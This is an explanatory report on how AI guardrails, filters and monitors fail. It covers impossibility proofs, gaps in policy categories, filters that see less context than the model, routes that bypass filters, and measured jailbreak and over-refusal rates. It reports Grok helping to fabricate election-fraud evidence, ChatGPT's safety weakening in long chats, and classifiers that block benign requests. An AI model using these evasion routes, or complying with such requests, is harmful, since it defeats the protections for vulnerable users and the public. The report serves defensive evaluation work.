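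Even a monitor that applies its rule perfectly may have the wrong rule. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four fixed checks on an AI agent that changed bookings for a simulated airline. The checks compared each proposed change with the booking database and used no AI model. With GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, the share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. One check, on whether the customer was entitled to cancel, was right all 161 times it fired. Another was right only 5% of the time because, although it was equally deterministic, its code didn't match the airline's policy well. The checks also failed open, meaning that a change could go through when a check itself failed, so the system did not meet the assumption that a monitor can stop every forbidden action.

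### Vassilev's proof about prompts

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publicised a different proof, by its scientist Apostol Vassilev. According to NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model...*, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt an attacker might write. Unlike the theorem about outputs, this claim has no exception for simple policies such as a list of banned words.

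Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025; published in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, May 2026) begins with an ideal system that has unlimited computing power and accepts prompts of any length. Such a system has infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless text to one gives a longer prompt that is also forbidden. The paper models guardrails as a "checker", which accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The main theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement that it can't verify, whatever proof it receives.

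The statement has the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". It is true of all but finitely many forbidden prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. A programmer could then write a program that tries every possible proof for every forbidden prompt until the checker accepts a proof, and then outputs that prompt. The length of this program is fixed except for the number n, which takes very few bits to write down. For a large enough n, the program is therefore much shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program that short can output. Because this is a contradiction, the checker cannot verify the statement for any forbidden prompt. The argument follows a version of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician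 Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

The unverifiable truth is about the length of programs that output a prompt, whereas a guardrail has to determine whether the prompt is forbidden. Vassilev concludes from this truth that some prompts will evade any policy, but doesn't explain how the conclusion follows. For some policies it is false. Suppose a company forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, of unlimited length, so the paper's assumptions hold. A word search still blocks every one of them, although it can't prove anything about the shortest program that would output them. A guardrail that blocks all prompts is also impossible to evade, which is why Amer and colleagues ask for a guardrail that avoids false alarms as well as misses.

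| | Amer and colleagues | Vassilev |
|---|---|---|
| What the guardrail judges | Outputs | Prompts |
| Main assumption | The model can produce every string | Prompts have no maximum length, and infinitely many are forbidden |
| What the proof rules out | Avoiding both misses and false alarms when the policy is undecidable | Verifying every true statement about forbidden prompts |
| Does the result depend on the policy? | Yes | No, according to the paper |

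Vassilev also offers a version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false, so the checker is right not to accept it and the case doesn't produce an unverifiable truth. With a length limit there are only finitely many prompts, and for any fixed policy a complete table of the forbidden ones would be an exact filter. Nobody could compile that table, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens and, as Vassilev observes, no organisation could test them all.

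The paper's informal argument is more persuasive. People can express the same request in endless ways, often ambiguously, and a guardrail based on patterns or inferred intent will misjudge some of them. This is enough to support NIST's advice to keep looking for prompts that get through, update the guardrails when someone finds one, and limit the damage in the meantime. NIST also notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find such prompts.

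### When outputs and running time are limited

Commercial models also limit the length of their answers, so they are not full and the theorem of Amer and colleagues doesn't apply to them directly. A model with a maximum output length has only finitely many possible outputs, so in principle an exact guardrail exists for any policy. But if the policy is undecidable for outputs of unlimited length, no single algorithm can produce the right guardrail for every maximum length. The theorem doesn't show whether the guardrail for a particular system would need little computation or an impractical amount.

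Pérez-Acle has a sharper result about programs that must finish within a time limit. A checker can always run such a program in isolation for the full time and see whether it opens the safe. No checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case, because a programmer can use the same trick that defeats the perfect predictor. The programmer writes a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early, the program still has time to make the prediction wrong. Pérez-Acle built a program of this kind for each of eight checkers, and only the checker that used the whole time limit was right about the program built to defeat it.

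Random programs were much easier to check. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million of these, of which about 1.6% broke the safety rule. An 8-step test missed 30.2% of the violations among the longest programs, but a 128-step test missed none at any length. These figures exclude programs whose behaviour the analysis couldn't settle. Random programs are not a sample of what AI agents write, so the percentages are weak evidence about real products. They do show that a check can be almost perfect on random programs and still fail on one designed to defeat it.

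An earlier paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), shows that, under unproved assumptions about cryptography, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model it protects can work for every model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which take little effort to create but a long time to solve. It constructs a model that has time to solve such a puzzle and follow the harmful instructions inside, while a much faster filter can't distinguish the puzzle from an innocent prompt. Ball, Gluch and colleagues acknowledge that this model may behave in a contrived way, and the result doesn't prove that any chatbot now on sale is like it. The assumption about speed is realistic, though, because a filter that costs as much to run as the model is rarely attractive.

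Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already applied Rice's theorem to models that write code. They also found a limit that holds for outputs of bounded length. Suppose a policy forbids any text that the recipient can decode into something forbidden. Any harmless sentence stands for a forbidden one in some code. If the model can apply any code that a user describes, and the guardrail has no information about which codes the user knows, it can't safely distinguish between outputs and has to allow all of them or block all of them. Exact guardrails for bounded outputs can still exist under Amer and colleagues' definition of a policy as a fixed set of strings, because Glukhov and colleagues' limit applies to policies that depend on what the recipient knows.

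### Error rates and the cost of an attacker

Making infinitely many errors may be less serious than it sounds, because a guardrail can be wrong about infinitely many strings that no model will ever output in practice. Amer and colleagues show that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error. For example, a guardrail could use a finite list of outputs that covers more than 99.9% of what the model produces in ordinary use. If it passes the permitted outputs on the list and blocks everything else, it has no misses, and fewer than one output in a thousand is a false alarm. This method works for any policy and any target error rate above zero.

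For a chatbot that composes new sentences, the list would be impossibly long, and someone would have to label every item correctly. The construction still shows that the theorem can't explain why a particular filter misses 5% of harmful messages. The miss rate depends on the filter and on how people use it, so Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate for a given use and adversary instead of promising that a system will never produce something harmful.

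The adversary needs separate treatment because an average over ordinary use reveals little about someone who is searching for a miss. Let α be the probability that an attacker is behind a given use of the system, σ the probability that the attacker then obtains a forbidden output, and λ the smallest loss that such an output causes. If no use has a negative loss, the expected loss per use is at least

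α × σ × λ.

Suppose one use in a million comes from an attacker, the attacker succeeds 5% of the time, and each success costs at least $1 million. The expected loss is at least 0.000001 × 0.05 × $1,000,000, or 5 cents per use. A service with 10 million uses a day would have an expected loss of at least $500,000 a day. Yet attackers would succeed in only one of every 20 million uses, so the company's average miss rate could look excellent.

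The company has to estimate the three inputs, and the theorem has no bearing on them. The bound also holds for decidable policies, because a badly built filter can miss things a better one would catch. Reducing the attacker's success rate from 5% to 0.5% lowers the minimum to half a cent per use. A sound guardrail would reduce the minimum to zero, but a success rate of zero against one attacker doesn't prove that the guardrail is sound, because another attacker may try something different.

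## In what ways do guardrails fail in practice?

Guardrails also fail when nobody is attacking them. An operator has to find out why a guardrail failed before repairing it, because a fix for one cause can be useless for another. For example, lowering a filter's threshold does not catch messages that never reach the filter.

### Rules narrower than the harm

A rule may be narrower than the harm it is meant to prevent, because its writer has to turn that harm into something software can detect. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives an example from ChatGPT, whose protections at first concentrated on acute self-harm. A user who hasn't slept for two nights might say enthusiastically that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The message doesn't mention suicide or injury, so it doesn't match a self-harm rule. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might not recognise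 the danger and could reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity.

After a failure like this, the filter's log looks normal because the rule worked as written. The operator is more likely to learn of the problem from complaints, news reports or specialists who read a sample of conversations. The sample has to include conversations the filter passed, since the flagged ones show only what the rule covers.

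The usual remedy is to rewrite the rule to target the harm itself. OpenAI planned an update to GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT, so that it would explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest. That was a change to the model, but a company can widen a filter's rule in the same way. A wider rule is harder to apply. Software can search for mentions of suicide fairly easily, but identifying "signs of a mental health crisis" takes judgment, and a student joking about working all night comes much closer to breaking the wider rule than the narrower one.

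### Harm that no rule covers

Sometimes a guardrail fails because no rule covers the subject. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, described a likely case to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Norden's team asked several chatbots to help produce fake evidence of election fraud on a large scale. Most refused. Grok, xAI's chatbot, complied, and its reply included the statement that election disinformation was not a disallowed activity.

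Norden guesses that this came from Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. xAI had published the prompt, and its list of disallowed activities included help with building a nuclear bomb but not election disinformation. The model itself interprets a system prompt, so the prompt isn't strictly a guardrail, but a gap in a filter's list of categories can have the same effect. When the team repeated the test later, Grok no longer made the remark but still complied, so the missing entry may not have been the whole explanation.

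Harmful material can also get through even when a rule covers it, if the classifier scores it too low. OpenAI said that when ChatGPT's filters failed to block something they should have, the classifier had usually underestimated how severe the material was.

The scores help an operator distinguish these two problems. If a harmful message scored just under the threshold in the right category, the threshold may be too high. If it scored close to zero in every category, the classifier may lack a category for that harm. OpenAI responded to its low scores by adjusting thresholds, which is quick but normally produces more false alarms. Adding a category takes longer because someone has to define it and, usually, label examples and retrain the classifier. The company also has to think of the harm first, and it may not do so until someone has suffered it.

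### Harmless requests that match a rule

Guardrails can also block harmless text, a problem that predates chatbots. In 1996 the internet provider AOL prevented people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. The filter looked for a string of letters and ignored the longer word around it. Matching only whole words avoids this error but misses obscenities joined to other letters.

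Classifiers take more context into account, but they can still react to features that harmful and harmless texts share. When Unit 42 set three cloud platforms to their strictest levels, each blocked at least one harmless request to review computer code. One blocked request contained a script for turning complex data into two- or three-dimensional charts. Unit 42 suggests that certain keywords or formats in the code made it look like an attack. One platform also blocked 95 mathematics questions, which is harder to explain. The tests predate March 2025, and few companies would use the strictest setting for everything, so the results are better evidence of which kinds of harmless request get blocked than of how often this happens now.

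Biology has a similar problem, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning a biological attack may use many of the same words. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes changes to a classifier that had been blocking benign requests to the company's model Claude Fable 5. Staff rewrote the classifier's policy with detailed exceptions for benign uses and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They created new training data from the policy, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests. According to Anthropic, it now blocks far fewer benign requests. However, each exception creates a risk that the classifier will mistake a harmful request for a permitted one.

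Operators usually notice false alarms sooner than misses because users complain about being blocked. But some users give up without complaining, so complaints understate the problem. A company can also check for false alarms by running a fixed set of harmless requests from doctors, programmers and other likely users through the filter after every change.

### Filters that see less than the model

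A chatbot's model normally receives the whole conversation, but its filter may not. Wang and colleagues distinguish guardrails that examine individual words or parts of words, those that examine one prompt or response, and those that examine the full conversation. If a customer tells the online pharmacy's chatbot that they want to die and two messages later asks, "How many can I take at once?", they could be asking about an overdose. A filter that receives only the latest message would approve it as an ordinary question about a dose.

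A filter and a model can also extract different information from the same text. Wang and colleagues describe early filters that measured perplexity, which is how improbable a piece of writing is according to a language model. High perplexity can reveal the garbled text that some automated attacks produce, but perplexity doesn't show what request a clearly written message contains, and the model acts on that request.

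An operator can look for this problem by running the filter twice on a sample of messages, once on each message alone and once with the conversation that preceded it. If the verdict changes, the filter lacked context it needed. Another sign is that the model often refuses requests that the filter has passed. This happened on two of the platforms in Unit 42's tests, where the model's safety training led it to refuse some of the requests that the input filter had missed.

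The remedy is to give the filter the same text as the model. Wang and colleagues measure a guardrail's drawbacks as extra delay, extra memory on the graphics processors that run it, and harmless requests blocked. The delay grows with the conversation. After 50 messages of 100 words each, a filter that reads only the newest message each time has processed 5,000 words, while one that rereads the whole conversation has processed 127,500, unless engineers find a way to reuse its earlier work.

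### Protection that weakens in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly direct a user to a suicide hotline when the user first mentions suicidal intent, then many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI didn't explain what causes the degradation.

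The statement is about the model's trained behaviour, not an outside filter, but it affects how much a company can rely on its filters. A filter that misses one in ten harmful requests may be good enough if the model refuses nearly all of the ones that get through. If the model becomes less likely to refuse after 200 messages, more of the missed requests will get harmful answers, although the filter hasn't changed.

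Tests that use single prompts can't detect a guardrail that weakens as a conversation gets longer. The operator needs test conversations of different lengths, with the same risky request placed early in some and late in others, to see whether the share of safe answers falls when the request comes later.

Some of OpenAI's remedies avoid the problem instead of solving it, such as reminders to take a break during long sessions and the transfer of sensitive conversations to safer models (*Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*). A more direct remedy came in May 2026, when *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. If a user expresses suicidal intent in one chat, ChatGPT can use these notes to take it into account in a later one.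 OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to recognise warning signs that build up within one conversation.

| OpenAI's test | Improvement in safe responses, suicide and self-harm | Improvement in safe responses, harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so these figures are hard to interpret. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. The company also wrote the test conversations to be difficult, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT responds safely to real users.

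The summaries also have drawbacks. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT respond to an innocent question as if it were dangerous. OpenAI also has to store sensitive information about its users, which it says it keeps only for a limited time. In ordinary chats, people who compared answers written with and without the summaries had no meaningful preference.

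### Routes that bypass the guardrail

Customers may use a model through an app, other companies' software through a developer interface, and employees through internal tools. A guardrail on one of these routes doesn't protect the others. The Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers* describes a January 2024 test in which about 50 experts rated five models' answers to voters' questions. The testers used the developer interfaces and noted that these don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites.

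The same issue came up in November 2026, when NPR reported on another test of chatbots' election answers. Anthropic suggested that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit behind the test said it got comparable results on the website. If that's right, inactive safeguards probably don't explain Claude's errors.

A risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 provides a much clearer case. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons, but those classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, where they talked to Anthropic's models and rated the answers, generating about 133 million exchanges.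 Outside vendors were responsible for vetting these people, and many of the vendors had weak screening.

The cause was a setting intended only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the usual records would not have shown the problem. Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message that people had sent through the platforms in that period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate tests of the model's defences, and 62 came from other use. This suggests there was little misuse, though the search depended on one model's judgment and may have missed some.

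An operator can detect a gap like this by comparing, for each route, the number of messages the model answered with the number the filter checked. The two should be equal, but on the feedback platforms the model answered about 133 million messages and the filter checked none. An operator could also find the gap by regularly sending, through every route, a test message that the filter should block.

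The usual remedy is to place the check at a point that every request must pass through to reach the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes wider monitoring of the company's internal use of AI agents, and new controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Checking every request uses computing power and adds delay, mostly for harmless traffic. Some staff, including those who test the model's defences, need unfiltered access to do their jobs. Each exemption creates another route without a guardrail, which someone has to keep track of.

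### Deliberate evasion

People can evade a filter because its rules or training examples cover only some of the ways to make a request. Someone whose request is blocked can change it and try again, and needs only one version to get through.

After an attacker evades a guardrail, the developer usually adds a rule or retrains the classifier on the example. This helps against the same request and others like it. But the attacker learns from the new refusals which approach has stopped working and can look for a different one.

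Between April and September 2026, Anthropic ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses, on its biological weapons classifiers. It then gave the same task to an automated system, using eight questions on each of three generations of the classifiers. The system beat the best human submission on 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounties. Replacing the classifiers with newer versions had not ended the search for weaknesses. Anthropic can use automated searches to find weaknesses before attackers do, but attackers with capable models may be able to automate their own.

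An account that has many similar requests blocked in a short time, followed by one that passes, may be evading the filter. The operator can limit the number of attempts, suspend the account and retrain the filter on what got through. These measures require staff and computing power for as long as the product is sold. They also catch some innocent people, such as security researchers and novelists, whose requests can resemble an attacker's.

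### Rules that depend on the model's labels

A sensible rule can still fail because it relies on information from the model it is supposed to guard. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with a backup driver behind the wheel. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 miles per hour.

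The car's software gave each object a label, such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian, and used it to predict where the object would go. It labelled objects it couldn't identify as "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions in its next prediction. As a woman walked steadily across the road, her label kept changing, so the software repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history of movement.

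| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
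| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. Even with that label, it would have had to track her consistently to predict that she would cross, because it had no built-in assumption that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. Another rule then applied. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the system held back the braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system didn't alert the driver when the delay began. When the delay ended, the system could no longer prevent the crash, and its design did not allow full braking just to make a crash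 less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

When the one-second delay began, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, so the delay alone does not explain the death. Braking could have worked earlier, but the system lost those seconds because its labels kept changing. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the first detection. The backup driver was streaming a television show on a phone, and The Nation Thailand reported that the NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. But the NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its software. Uber had turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid possible interference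 between radars.

The system reported no faults during the trip, so an operator relying on error messages would not have noticed the problem. But the recorded data included the label changes. Counting how often these happened, and how often the braking delay began, could have revealed the problem on earlier trips. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and some drivers told investigators they had occasionally encountered people crossing outside a crosswalk.

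The general remedy is to base the rule on measurements that don't depend on the label, such as an object's position and speed. This usually causes more false alarms, because the car may brake for something that a correct label would have shown was harmless. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed. It also shortened the braking delay in stages, checking the effect as it went, and then removed it. Uber let the car brake fully to reduce the severity of a crash, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

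## How often do guardrails fail when they are tested?

Qwen3Guard-8B, a version of the Alibaba classifier, missed 18% of the harmful prompts in one recent test and 46% in another. Both figures can be right, because a miss rate depends on the guardrail, the test inputs, and whether testers may keep trying after a block.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed record for a single line of guardrails. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers placed around the company's model Claude. One reads the prompt, and the other scores the answer as Claude writes it. A language model generated the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The classifiers were mainly intended to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single methods of evasion that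 work on most forbidden questions in a subject.

The researchers invited 405 people to break an early version and offered up to $15,000 for answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was unusable as a product.

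The better-known figures come from a later version with new training data and thresholds. It blocked 95% of prepared attempts to extract information about chemical weapons, while the model's own safety training blocked 14%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it used 23.7% more computing power. This version was commercially viable, but the paper tested it automatically, and the long human test was of an earlier version that was not viable. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation produced one universal jailbreak.

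*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successors. The first change was to have one classifier read the answer together with the prompt. This took more compute, so the researchers put a small screening classifier in front of the large one, much as OpenAI does. In the final system, a linear probe does the screening. The probe is a simple formula that scores harm from numbers the model has already computed while writing, so running it takes almost no extra compute.

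In each test, people tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability when one method produced answers to more than five of them with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost (first generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
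| Prompt and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain because the counts are so small. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable and every attempt were independent, a difference this large in favour of the last one would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is also not an ordinary miss rate, because testers learn from each block and can reuse a method once it works. The time taken to find the one success, about 30 hours, may be more informative.

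The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper. Compared with the first-generation system in the table, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more often than the two before it.

No tester in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme had found some for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, announced what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic's own automated search later that year also suggests that automation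 helps attackers, since it matched or beat every human submission.

### Outside tests of commercial systems

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the research group FAR.AI tested systems that companies were selling in July 2026. The group sent requests through the developer interfaces, so each result reflects the combined effect of the model's safety training and any filters. It combined publicly known evasion methods into 1,000 random variants, and an experienced tester put together 500 more. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five subjects, such as biology or cyberattacks.

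| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The true counts are probably higher, because a language model graded the answers and people who checked a sample found that it had missed 23.6% of the real successes. If it missed them evenly, a variant that worked on all 72 requests would score about 76%, just above the threshold, while one that worked on 65 would score about 69% and not count. The grader probably catches blatant successes more reliably than borderline ones, so the effect may be smaller. Timm and colleagues found no sign that grading errors changed the ranking.

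All 360 requests in the test were harmful, so the results don't show how many legitimate questions Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refuse.

The researchers also fixed the variants in advance, leaving out methods that adapt to a system's responses. Such methods can work better against strong defences but cost more to run. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute do adapt their attacks, and according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, they had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. This is consistent with the two zeros in FAR.AI's table, which come from newer systems and an easier test.

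The institute measures how long an expert needs to break a system's safeguards. Breaking the protections against biological misuse took 10 minutes on one system and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. But basic, widely available methods still worked on some recent systems, and protections outside biology were often much weaker. More capable models weren't reliably better protected, and the institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards. Expert hours are a useful measure for deliberate misuse, but they are of little use for judging how well a system protects a distressed user who isn't trying to evade anything.

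Unit 42's older test of three cloud platforms at their strictest settings measured how often guardrails block harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. It used 123 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. The input filters blocked 53%, 91% and 92% of the harmful prompts, and 0.1%, 0.6% and 13.1% of the harmless ones, respectively. The platform that blocked 92% stopped two more harmful prompts than the one that blocked 91%, but also 125 more harmless ones.

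In the same test, with the input filters off, the output filters blocked two, one and none of the 123 cases. The model itself had refused many of the requests, which left the output filters nothing to block in those cases, so counting every unblocked case as a filter failure would overstate the failure rate.

### Why one guard model gets several miss rates

Developers publish many guard models, so outsiders can compare them on the same inputs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten of them on 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. Faulkner and colleagues tested three guard models on 13 public collections and averaged the results, giving each collection equal weight.

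| Test | Guard model | Harmful inputs missed | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Qwen3Guard-8B | 18.0% | 8.8% |
| Young | WildGuard-7B | 22.0% | 8.2% |
| Young | Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 22.9% | 12.0% |
| Young | Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.2% | 2.7% |
| Faulkner and colleagues | Qwen3Guard-8B | 46% | 7% |
| Faulkner and colleagues | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 49% | 6% |
| Faulkner and colleagues | Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 59% | 10% |

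Familiarity with the test prompts is part of the explanation. Most of Young's prompts came from public collections, which developers may have used in training, but 145 were new. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, a weaker model overall, fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. A sample of 145 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop.

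Qwen3Guard may have done worse on Young's new prompts because it had memorised the public ones, or because the new ones were harder, as Young wrote them in styles expected to get through. The test can't separate the two effects; that would take new prompts as blunt as the public ones. Either way, a company whose users don't write like the public collections shouldn't expect the published rate.

Measured failure rates also depend on how harm is defined. Several of the collections that Faulkner and colleagues used contain instructions hidden in documents or emails to hijack an AI system. If a filter has no category for such texts, the test records a miss even though the filter applied its policy correctly. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found this pattern more generally: four dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, but could miss more outside the categories their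 developers had documented. Models disagree even within one category. Two general-purpose models flagged the statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, while a third let it through, perhaps because it contains no slur.

False-alarm rates vary just as much. *Exstill* (2026), which compares its own guard with others, reports that gpt-oss-safeguard and two smaller Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless items, while its own guard flagged 9.8%. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), Llama Guard 3 8B flagged less than 0.1% of harmless material on average, but that figure is misleading on its own because the same model missed 78.2% of Young's harmful prompts.

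Developers who run their own comparisons choose the test sets, the competitors and the settings, and these choices can skew the results even if no one cheats. When Young changed only the template that presented each prompt to ShieldGemma-2B, a guard model from Google, its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A developer who knows the best template for one model and guesses the templates for the others will get results that favor the first. Two other models in Young's test answered the harmful request instead of classifying it in 13.6% and 11.1% of responses.

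Averages across kinds of attack can also hide a weakness. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found PolyGuard-8B among the best balanced on prompts. It missed 9.58% of harmful prompts and blocked 9.11% of harmless ones. But under one class of attack, its F1 score for judging final answers was 29.89%.

Guardrails also differ greatly in speed. According to its developers, *GLiGuard* (2026), a small classifier, takes 26 milliseconds per check and is up to 16.6 times faster than larger guard models. Its F1 score on prompts was within 1.7 points of the best. The largest model in that comparison did substantially worse than several smaller ones, so using more computing power doesn't reliably reduce misses.

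### Can anyone tell whether a particular decision was right?

A miss rate summarizes many decisions, but after an incident people usually want to know about a single one. That decision can be hard to check because the guardrail may be a closed service that returns only "allow" or "block", and privacy promises may keep staff from reading the message. Faulkner and colleagues built CorrectGuard for this situation. It gives the message and the guardrail's verdict to a separate model, which predicts whether the verdict is correct.

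To imitate unlabelled traffic, the researchers prepared the separate model on 12 of their 13 collections and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each collection. They treated the three open guard models in the table above as if they were closed. Trusting every verdict would have been right 58%, 68% and 69% of the time, while the best method for each guard, based on the language model GPT-5.4, made correct predictions 84%, 79% and 83% of the time.

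CorrectGuard is in effect a second guardrail. There are only two possible verdicts, so predicting that "allow" is wrong is the same as predicting "block". Its predictions aren't independent knowledge of the correct verdict, and it does best here when the first guardrail is weak.

Some versions also produce a probability that the verdict is correct, which is useful for ranking. Keeping only the top-ranked 24% to 36% of verdicts, depending on the guard, held the error rate to 10% or less. The rest could go to a stronger checker.

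But the probabilities are inaccurate. If a model gives 100 verdicts a 90% chance of being correct, about 90 should be correct. On unfamiliar collections, even the best version's probabilities were off by about 21 percentage points on average. An operator can therefore say that one verdict looks more doubtful than another, but can't assume that a verdict rated 90% has a 90% chance of being correct, or average the figures to estimate the guardrail's overall accuracy. The researchers could find the point at which the error rate reached 10% only because their test data had labels.

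When privacy rules prohibit even automated reading of a message, CorrectGuard can use a scrambled numerical representation of it instead. At the same 10% error rate, this version retained 14.4% of the verdicts for one guard and less than 2% for the other two.

### What a test with no misses proves

Suppose a company runs 3,000 harmful test inputs through its filter and the filter blocks every one. If the filter's true miss rate is m and the inputs are independent, the chance of this result is

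(1 − m)³⁰⁰⁰.

If a guardrail's miss rate is 0.1%, the chance of finding no misses in 3,000 tests is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher miss rate would make a clean result less likely. A clean result therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a miss rate below about 0.1%, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. For n tests without a miss, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

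| Harmful inputs tested, none missed | Highest miss rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Misses per day at that rate, with 1,000 harmful messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
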